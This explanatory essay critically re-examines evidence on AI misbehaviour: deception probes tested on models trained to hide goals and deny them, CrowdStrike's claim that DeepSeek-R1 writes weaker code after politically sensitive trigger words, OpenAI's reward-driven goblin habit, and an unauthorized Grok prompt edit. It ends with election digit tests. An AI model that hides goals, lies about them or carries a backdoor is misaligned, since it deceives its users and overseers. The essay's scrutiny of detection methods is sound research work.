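Natarajan and colleagues recommend narrower probes, each trained for one kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, the probe trained with the standard wording had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the team picked those probes after seeing the results. On new synthetic data, the probe designed for a given kind of deception beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. Running all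 16 probes, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, could produce a combined false-positive rate of up to 16%.

A reviewer can dismiss many false alarms by glancing at the prompt and seeing that the model was helping an actor or playing "wrong answers only". Alarms about hidden goals are much harder to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both denied having a particular goal, although one had been trained to pursue it. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The researchers could tell which alarms were correct because they had trained the models themselves, but a reviewer reading the transcripts would see the same denial from both models.

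Even training records do not always show whether a model is lying. Another of their models learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" that it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but otherwise it missed nearly every lie the model told them. The training records cannot settle this because they document what the researchers taught the model, not what it believes in a given conversation.

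## DeepSeek-R1: weaker code after politically sensitive words

A model's ordinary output can also raise an alarm, without anyone examining its weights or activations. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

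Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They put a system prompt, an instruction that tells the model what role to play, before each task. The basic version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". They added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 wordings and ran every task five times with each, for 250 responses per wording and 30,250 per model. A second language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

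R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

This looks like a backdoor because the added words have nothing to do with the task. In one example, R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal notifications. When the prompt mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, the code contained hard-coded secrets and read user data unsafely, yet R1 still described it as following PayPal's best practices. But the effect is much weaker than a typical planted trigger's, which works almost every time. If the 8.2-point rise is real, the added words changed about one response in twelve.

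### Sixty-eight responses out of 250

The 27.2% is 68 of 250 responses. CrowdStrike does not say how many responses the 19% baseline is based on. If it combined 12 general contexts with 9 places or groups (counting "none" in both lists) and used 13 named organisations on their own, its list of modifiers gives 121 wordings. Only one of those has nothing added, so the baseline would also have 250 responses, and a standard test of two proportions would give a p-value of about 0.03. If the baseline instead pools all 12 contexts without a place or group, it has 3,000 responses and p is about 0.002. Treating the 19% as exactly known gives a p-value of about 0.001.

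None of these passes a Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons, about 0.0004. If every wording had a true rate of 19%, the highest of 120 measured rates would be around 25% by chance.

That threshold is right for someone who noticed the Tibet result only after looking through all the wordings. It is too strict if the researchers predicted the result, and CrowdStrike does say that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. The company also reports significant results for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet generally, so its case does not depend on a single wording. However, it does not say which test it used or how many wordings gave significant results. At the 5% level, 120 comparisons on an unaffected model would produce about six significant results, with about three of them showing weaker code.

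Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike chose its worst results, because CrowdStrike reports the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. On the reading above, Tibet appears in 12 wordings with 3,000 responses. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses that named no place would be a far better test than the single scenario. A difference of about three percentage points would be detectable even after correcting for comparisons across all eight places and groups.

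An earlier account of the research makes the Tibet figure look even weaker. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report, which gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place named and calls them the riskiest type of request. If both figures come from the same experiment, asking for a control system accounts for 3.8 percentage points of the rise and mentioning Tibet for the other 4.4. The counts would be 57 responses without Tibet and 68 with it, a difference with a p-value of about 0.26.

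The same report gives 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. If that refusal rate applied here, about 97 responses contained code, and the comparison with 22.8% gives a p-value of roughly 0.0003. This is much stronger evidence that the name of a group can affect R1's code, although Western models also refuse to help this group.

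All these p-values depend on the 250 responses being independent, but the responses are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. A rise of 8.2 points is about 20 responses, which could come from four tasks changing from always safe to always vulnerable. Four changed tasks would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The evidence for a general effect would be much stronger if the 20 responses came from 20 different tasks. The simple test can also understate the evidence, because every wording used the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. Comparing the wordings task by task would fix both problems.

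Refusals complicate the results for Falun Gong and the Islamic State because they can change the mix of tasks that R1 completes. Suppose R1 writes vulnerable code for 5% of easy tasks and 33% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 19%. If R1 then refuses 80% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, it refuses 45% overall, and the rate of vulnerable code among the remaining responses rises to 28%, even though the code for each kind of task is as good as before.

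### When the judge makes mistakes

CrowdStrike checked its AI judge against a person who scored 85 randomly selected responses. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, so it made about eight mistakes. It also had an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that combines the share of vulnerable responses the judge caught with the share of its alarms that were correct:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + mistakes)

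An F1 of 0.89 with eight mistakes implies about 32 correct alarms, so roughly four in ten of the checked responses must have been vulnerable. That is a far higher share than in R1's baseline. The sample may have included responses from weaker models.

The lower base rate makes the judge's alarms less reliable for R1. Suppose four of the mistakes were false alarms and four were misses. The judge would then catch 89% of vulnerable responses and wrongly flag 8% of safe ones. It would report a rate of 19% for a model whose true rate was 13.4%:

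0.89 × 13.4% + 0.08 × 86.6% ≈ 19%

More than a third of the responses it marked as vulnerable would actually be safe.

Mistakes that are equally common under every wording make a real difference between wordings look smaller, by about a fifth in this example, but cannot create one. A false difference can appear if the judge wrongly flags code more often under some wordings than others. If R1's true rate stayed at 13.4% and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 8% to about 18% for Tibet, the measured rate would rise to 27% with no change in the code.

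This could happen because generated code often contains the customer's name in comments, page titles or variable names, and the judge is a language model with its own associations. The check on 85 responses could not have revealed it, because it covered less than one response per wording across the 121 wordings, and only about eight for Tibet across all contexts. A simple control would be to replace "Tibet" with another place name in finished code and have the judge score both versions.

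### Sabotage, censorship or distraction

If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Somebody may have sabotaged R1 by training it to write weak code for groups that Beijing dislikes. The weaker code could also be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules. Or any unusual detail in a prompt may make the code worse, perhaps because the model uses part of its reasoning to decide whether the detail matters. The Washington Post report adds the possibility that code connected with Tibet or Xinjiang was poorer in the training data.

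CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. The code for the Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the language the task required, which supports this view, since a saboteur would presumably want working software with a hidden vulnerability.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's models treat Chinese political subjects differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But the censorship explanation also requires that political training leads to insecure code, which remains a hypothesis.

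CrowdStrike suggests that emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, could explain that link. They fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. This wider effect did not appear when the users in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of assistant to be, as well as how to write bad code. In another version of the experiment, the models misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger.

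CrowdStrike suggests an effect in the opposite direction, in which political training teaches R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and this association then leads to worse code. This is plausible, but Betley and colleagues trained on behaviour that harmed the user from the start, and training a model to refuse to discuss Tibet is much milder.

The explanation based on unusual details is the easiest to test. CrowdStrike sent the same 30,250 prompts to each model, so it should already know whether mentioning Tibet weakened the Western models' code, but it published only their baseline rates. *CIPHER* (2026) measured how prompt wording affected code from seven models. Prompts that encouraged insecure code produced vulnerabilities in 76.9% of responses, neutral prompts in 74.2% and prompts that asked for security in 71.7%. An 8.2-point effect from an irrelevant phrase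 would be larger than that 5.2-point range, though the two studies used different tasks and scoring.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Sabotage | Censorship side effect | Unusual details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an obscure, uncontroversial place | No change | No change | Weaker code |
| Give Western models the same prompts | No change | Little change | Weaker code |
| Remove the censorship from the model | Gap may remain | Gap closes | Gap remains |
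| Add only censorship training to another model | No new gap | Gap appears | No new gap |

The most informative experiment would start with an open model that has no political filtering. Researchers would train one copy to refuse questions about Chinese politics or give official answers, with no code in the training data. They would train a second copy to refuse an unrelated subject, such as gambling, and a third to write insecure code after the trigger words. They would then give all four models, including the original, three versions of the same coding tasks: one for Tibet, one for an equally obscure but uncontroversial place, and one that doesn't say who the code is for.

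If only the first and third copies wrote weaker code when prompts mentioned Tibet, censorship training would be enough to cause the effect. The third copy would also show which flaws sabotage produces and how regularly, for comparison with R1. The experiment would identify only possible causes, so establishing what actually weakened R1's code would require DeepSeek's training data and logs.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature in a DeepSeek-R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and varied its strength while the model answered political questions. An easier test would be to vary the same feature while the model writes code for Tibet. This would show whether the quality of the code changes along with the model's political alignment.

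### A "kill switch" in the headlines

CrowdStrike's phrase "intrinsic kill switch" refers to R1's refusals, not its insecure code. In some of the refused Falun Gong requests, R1's written reasoning described the group as sensitive and included a detailed plan for the program, but the answer that followed was a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, the refusal must have come from the model itself. Ordinary refusal training could produce this pattern if it affected final answers more than the reasoning before them, so the pattern doesn't establish that somebody built a separate mechanism for the purpose, as "kill switch" suggests.

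CrowdStrike writes in its summary that the likelihood of severe flaws rises "by up to 50%". The actual relative increase for Tibet is 43%, or 19% when compared with prompts for an industrial control system that name no place. Elsewhere in the report, the company is careful to say that it lacks the information to explain the effect and that the trigger words do not always produce insecure code.

Some of the coverage left out this caution. VentureBeat wrote, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." VentureBeat also misreported a follow-up test in which R1 built a web application for a Uyghur community and left its administration panel open to anyone. It said the flaws disappeared when the researchers switched to a neutral context, but CrowdStrike had found less severe flaws in the comparison site, which was for a football fan club. CrowdStrike doesn't say how often it repeated the test,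 and a site for another small minority would have been a closer comparison.

FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, raises the possibility of intent in its title, although CrowdStrike had called intent unlikely. The brief also states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike had reported this about the refusals. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an automated entry in an international database, classed the finding as an incident with realised harm, although the flawed code came from an experiment. The Hacker News kept CrowdStrike's statement that the effect is a long-term average.

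CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about hidden flaws in AI-written code. That is no reason to dismiss its measurements, but it makes the missing rates for individual wordings more important. DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covered the findings. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China objected in October 2026 to a US ban on DeepSeek's products in federal civilian agencies, but the objection was about the ban rather than the findings.

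### Tests of later models

The nearest thing to a replication is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a US consultancy that works for the government. It tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the same kind of system prompt. When the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models, one of them DeepSeek's V4-Pro, rose by 5% and 20%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

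These results are hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, whereas Booz Allen found that most of the Chinese models did worse for the US government. The findings could both be right because the models tested were different, but anyone alleging deliberate sabotage would have to explain why the target changed.

Booz Allen's sample is also small. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, each combination would have seven or eight responses. The company says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it recommends banning the models from government and critical infrastructure.

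DeepSeek's newer models still seem to filter political subjects. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests involving factual claims critical of China. The service that runs the model may cause some of this filtering. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 differed from other models on sensitive Chinese topics, but a version hosted by Amazon did not. Anyone repeating CrowdStrike's study would therefore need to run the same weights CrowdStrike used.

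Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, came closest to testing the cause. It repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the customer (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). It then attacked each running application, which avoids relying on a biased judge. Applications for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. A Japanese news article by 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 applications for each customer, p is about 0.025 for the difference.

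Hirundo then removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party from its weights and repeated the tests. The gap between the two contractors disappeared, as did two others Hirundo had found, which is what the censorship explanation predicts. But Hirundo had compared several customers on two kinds of flaw. If it chose these three gaps because they were large, they would tend to shrink in any second test, even of the unmodified model. Hirundo could check this by retesting the original model, along with a copy from which it had removed something unrelated.

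The applications also all came from a single task, so the result may not extend to other kinds of software. Even if it does, it doesn't rule out sabotage, because an edit that removes political training from the weights might also remove a planted trigger.

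## Goblins in GPT-5 models and an altered prompt in Grok

Explaining R1's weaker code would require records that DeepSeek holds. In two other cases, the developer investigated its own chatbot and published a cause. When answering unrelated questions, OpenAI's ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up violence against white people in South Africa. OpenAI traced the goblins to an ordinary part of its training, while xAI attributed Grok's replies to an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

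### A rise in two words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%.

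The counts confirmed the researcher's impression but did not establish that training was responsible. Users might have changed what they asked about, for instance after the release of a popular fantasy game. The researcher had also picked the words after seeing them in answers, so the rise could have been due to chance. When GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often a few months later, chance became a poor explanation, because OpenAI already knew which words to count.

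The second investigation found that the goblins clustered among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore:

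(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly, and a 78-fold difference makes general causes unlikely. But at least two specific causes remain possible. The goblins might have come from the prompt's instruction to use playful language rather than from training, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about fantasy games more often. Neither would easily explain the one-third of mentions that came from responses without the nerdy personality.

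### Tracing the habit to a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from this stage of training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

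uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one

Both groups of answers came from the same task, so differences in what users asked about could not explain the result. The reward originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That percentage is less informative because OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, which could be as few as 21, with 16 leaning towards creatures. If the reward favoured neither outcome and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would lean towards creatures about 1.3% of the time. Among 20 neutral reward signals, the chance of at least one such result would be about 24%. But OpenAI had suspected its personality training before it ran the comparison, and the signal it found belonged to the personality that had already stood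 out in the usage figures. That agreement is stronger evidence than the 76.2% alone.

The comparison also doesn't show that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness instead. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the goblin in each answer with a plain word and scoring the answer again. Training would make goblins more common in either case.

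### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins appeared elsewhere, it tracked how often they occurred during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which counts against the prompt alone as an explanation. This is compatible with the large gap between the two groups, because doubling both rates would leave the ratio at 78.

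OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training, much as training on insecure code changed answers to unrelated questions in emergent misalignment. The parallel rise in both rates is not conclusive, since another part of training that favoured mentioning creatures in every context would have had the same effect. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test.

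An outside experiment suggests that such transfer depends on what the model learned earlier. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to mention goblins with no system prompt, with a persona prompt, or with first one and then the other. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of training prompt.

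| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training a model to mention goblins under a persona hardly changed its answers to other prompts. When the model had already learned to mention goblins without a persona, the same training raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. If GPT-5 models already had a slight tendency to mention creatures in ordinary conversation, the Nerdy reward could have strengthened it everywhere. However, Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models produced their own answers and received rewards for some of them. The experiment shows that a habit can spread this way,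 but it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

OpenAI also found that the habit could spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so the next model can learn a habit that a reward encouraged in an earlier one. OpenAI searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

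OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit was still in its training material. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

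As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can see how GPT-5.5 behaves when the habit isn't suppressed.

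### What outsiders could find out

Outsiders could confirm that the habit existed. Arena, a site that compares language models, published a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and noted that it used no instruction against gremlins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, collects guesses about the cause. One guess was that a few human raters loved goblin imagery and training exaggerated their preference. Another was that the model had picked up programmers' slang.

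*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* then reports about an hour of tests on several GPT models. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode* treats this as evidence against a side effect of training on feedback, but that conclusion turned out to be wrong. One-word answers leave no room for the metaphors in which the habit appeared, and ten longer answers are too few to detect a rare habit. A model that mentions goblins in 5% of its answers would produce none in ten about 60% of the time.

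Better tests could have measured the habit but could not have identified the reward signal behind it. That required answers from training and their scores. The 78-fold figure required ChatGPT usage data broken down by personality, the evidence of spread required measurements made during training, and the search for reused answers required the fine-tuning data. OpenAI is the only source for all of this. Its explanation is coherent and includes an admission of error, but nobody outside the company has had the chance to check it.

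### Grok's unprompted replies

On 14 May 2025, users of Musk's social network X noticed that Grok was answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, give several examples, including one in which a user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name and Grok answered, then added a paragraph about attacks on farms. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

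xAI explained the episode late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat reprints. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, according to the company, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. A system prompt accompanies every question that users send, so one added line can affect every conversation at once without any training.

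Some of the public evidence supports this explanation. Before the statement, the computer scientist Jen Golbeck had sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received an answer about white genocide. She told Newsday (2025) that chatbot replies usually vary but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them. CNBC reporters reproduced the replies from several accounts, as described in *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (NBC DFW, 2025). These observations are good evidence of a common instruction, but not that it was unauthorised, because an instruction approved by xAI's management would have produced the same replies.

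Only xAI's own statement supports that part of the explanation, the exact time and the claim that review was bypassed. VentureBeat notes that xAI gave no names and no technical details of the change. The times on Grok's public posts might have helped check when the change began, but someone deleted many of the posts. The replies stopped within hours, which fits a quick edit to a prompt, but a company can also quickly suppress a trained habit by adding an instruction, as OpenAI did in Codex.

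Grok's explanations were little help. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have received an instruction, citing posts and news reports about its behaviour. By Thursday morning it denied this. In its reply to Nolan and Smith, it said xAI had told it to accept white genocide as real, although in the HBO answer it had described itself as sceptical of both sides. A chatbot can sometimes quote its system prompt, which is part of its input. The exact wording would have been useful evidence, but none of these answers included it. After xAI's statement, Grok repeated the company's version and referred to a "rogue employee".

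An earlier incident makes xAI's explanation more plausible. In February 2025, Grok temporarily avoided sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the prompt had been changed and blamed an employee who made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. A deliberate change like this counts as tampering if the employee had no authority to make it, even if they meant well.

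### The same behaviour from a prompt or from training

The goblin experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a few answers are not enough to tell whether a prompt or training made a model mention goblins. To create training examples, they used a system prompt that told a model always to include a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, the model invoked "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then trained models on such answers, and those models mentioned goblins without being told to.

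ChatGPT and Grok each kept raising an irrelevant subject, which either a misplaced reward or an altered prompt could have caused. The output offered clues to the cause, since Grok's replies were suddenly almost identical and ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often over several releases. But those clues could not establish whether anyone had acted without permission. Investigators needed direct evidence from ChatGPT's reward scores and training data, and from the history of changes to Grok's prompt.

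xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two months later, Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out a gap in that record. After Grok had produced antisemitic replies in July, an official account of the incident blamed a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people, but the line was missing from the published history. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use, since a list that employees update by hand can omit the very change an investigator needs to see.

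## Digit tests of vote counts

Election analysts often have only the published vote counts. They may have no ballots to recount, no observers at the polling stations and no reliable results from earlier elections. Digit tests can still be used because they require only the counts. The analyst compares the digits in the counts with those an honest election should produce, which serve as the null model.

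The best-known null model of this kind is Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many sets of numbers:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers should begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. In a 2009 column for the Wall Street Journal, Bialik explains the pattern with a $1 investment that grows by 10% a year. The investment takes 7.3 years to grow from $1 to $2, but only 1.1 years to grow from $9 to $10. Someone who looked at many such investments at random moments would find about six and a half times as many amounts beginning with 1 as with 9.

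Benford's law works best when the numbers cover several powers of ten. Chance's *Benford's Law and County-Level Votes in US Presidential Elections* gives the example of towns in Pennsylvania, whose 2010 populations ranged from 10 to 1,526,006. If all the numbers lie within a single power of ten, their first digits mostly reflect their size.

### Precincts of similar size

American officials count votes by precinct, and the precincts in a district tend to have similar numbers of voters. If the votes cast per precinct are spread evenly between 400 and 900, and one candidate wins 70% in each, the winner's counts run from 280 to 630 and the loser's from 120 to 270.

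| First digit | Benford's law | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 5.7% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 7 to 9 | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |

Neither candidate's counts come close to following Benford's law, although nobody has cheated. If the winner's share varied between 60% and 80%, the winner's lowest possible count would be 240, so there would still be no leading 1s. Adding more precincts of the same kind would only make the p-value smaller.

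Vote totals from larger areas fit Benford's law better. A major candidate's county totals usually have between three and seven digits, according to Chance. But Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who pioneered digit tests of elections, writes in his *Note on the presidential election in Iran, June 2009* that large totals mix so many local conditions that they may follow the law even when many of the local counts are wrong. Tests of large totals are therefore less likely to reveal local fraud.

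### The dispute over second digits

Because of the problem with precinct sizes, Mebane argued for testing the second digit instead. Benford's law gives its probabilities as:

P(second digit is d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1 to 9

Under Benford's law, the expected frequencies of second digits range from 12.0% for a 0 to 8.5% for a 9, and the mean second digit is 4.187. In the example above, the winner's second digits average about 4.43. They fit Benford's law much better than the first digits did, but with 1,000 precincts the gap between the means would still be more than two and a half standard errors, enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

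Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) argue in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* that second-digit tests do little better than a coin toss. They simulated two-candidate elections in 1,000 districts, with each voter choosing the candidate closer to them on two issues. They added fraud by moving 0% to 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. The test flagged a candidate's list of counts if its mean second digit differed from 4.187 at the 1% significance level.

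When district sizes varied, the test flagged 57 of 170 honest lists (34%) and 68 of 170 fraudulent ones (40%). With an accurate null model, it would have flagged only about 1% of the honest lists. At these rates, even if half of all lists were fraudulent, 54% of the alarms would be correct. When every district had the same number of voters, the test flagged more honest lists than fraudulent ones (80 of 102, compared with 72).

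Ukraine's 2004 presidential runoff provides real votes for checking the second-digit test. After extensive fraud in November, the Supreme Court ordered a new vote between the same two candidates in December, in which observers reported few irregularities. Benford's law predicts a mean second digit of 4.187. Across 755 counties, the mean for the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the fraudulent vote fitted the law better. The standard error for 755 counties is about 0.10, and neither mean differs from the prediction at the 5% level, so the test did not detect the November fraud or clearly flag the December vote.

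A second Ukrainian case shows the effect of precinct size. Deckert and colleagues conclude that officials in the Donetsk region in 2007 moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists. These votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total, yet the party's mean second digit was an unremarkable 4.08. Regions lost at most a tenth of its votes, but its mean was 3.66. The mean was 4.43 in precincts where Regions had between 100 and 1,000 votes and 1.00 where it had more, presumably because most of those counts were only a little above 1,000. The low overall mean seems to result from this mix of precinct sizes rather than from the transferred votes.

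Mebane (2011) replied in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*. He agreed that a mean second digit significantly different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud, but he called the simulations irrelevant because they relied on normal distributions, whose second digits generally do not follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. Some of the simulated precincts had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than real ones, and the 2004 Ukrainian data came from whole counties.

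The objection about size is not enough to defend the test, which still flagged 37% of honest lists and 44% of fraudulent ones in the simulations where districts varied around an average of 1,000 voters. The Donetsk data also came from precincts. Mebane's stronger objection is that Deckert and colleagues never showed that their simulated digits resembled those of any real election, so their error rates may not apply to real elections.

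Mebane proposed that analysts use the political setting, including how voters respond to the candidates' chances, to work out which second digits to expect, and then look for departures from them. In Los Angeles, the second digits of presidential votes departed from Benford's law in both 2000 and 2004, and he writes that no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there. His proposal makes the test easier to defend but removes much of its appeal, because the analyst needs to know much about local politics as well as the counts. Mebane described the usefulness of second-digit tests as an open question.

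In *When Does the Second-Digit Benford's Law-Test Signal an Election Fraud?*, Shikano and Mack (2011) applied the standard test to Germany's 2009 federal election, which had faced no serious allegations of fraud. The test still indicated fraud in a number of constituencies. When they compared the same results with simulated election data instead of the usual theoretical distribution, they found no significant departure. False alarms were most likely where precincts were similar and vote counts fell within a particular range.

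Khilar's false alarms on slowly trained models also came from an unsuitable reference. But a simulated reference is harder to build for a disputed election. If the analyst bases the simulation on the suspect results, any fraud in them may become part of what counts as normal.

### Last digits and invented numbers

The last digit of a vote count depends much less on the size of the precinct. In the example with precincts of 400 to 900 votes, the winner's counts cover 35 complete groups of ten, such as 280 to 289, so every last digit is equally common. *What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco, 2012) shows that this holds for a wide variety of distributions, as long as the counts don't cluster in a very narrow range and few of them have only one or two digits.

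The test looks for counts that officials have made up. It relies on people being bad at inventing random numbers. They favour some digits, avoid repeating a digit and choose neighbouring digits too often. In an experiment that Beber and Scacco cite, 458 students each wrote down 25 random digits. About 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, compared with the 8% expected by chance.

Known fabrications also provide some evidence for the test. Beber and Scacco describe three investigations of medical research in which the researchers admitted wrongdoing. In each case, the last digits of the suspect data were unevenly distributed, while those of comparable, unsuspected data were not. Three cases are not enough to establish a detection rate, but the investigators could check the test against confessions, which most disputed elections lack.

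For comparison with a clean election, Beber and Scacco used vote counts from 5,976 wards in Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election. Each last digit appeared about equally often. When they tested some 200 municipalities separately for unusual pairs of digits, a few fell outside the 95% limits, as expected with so many tests.

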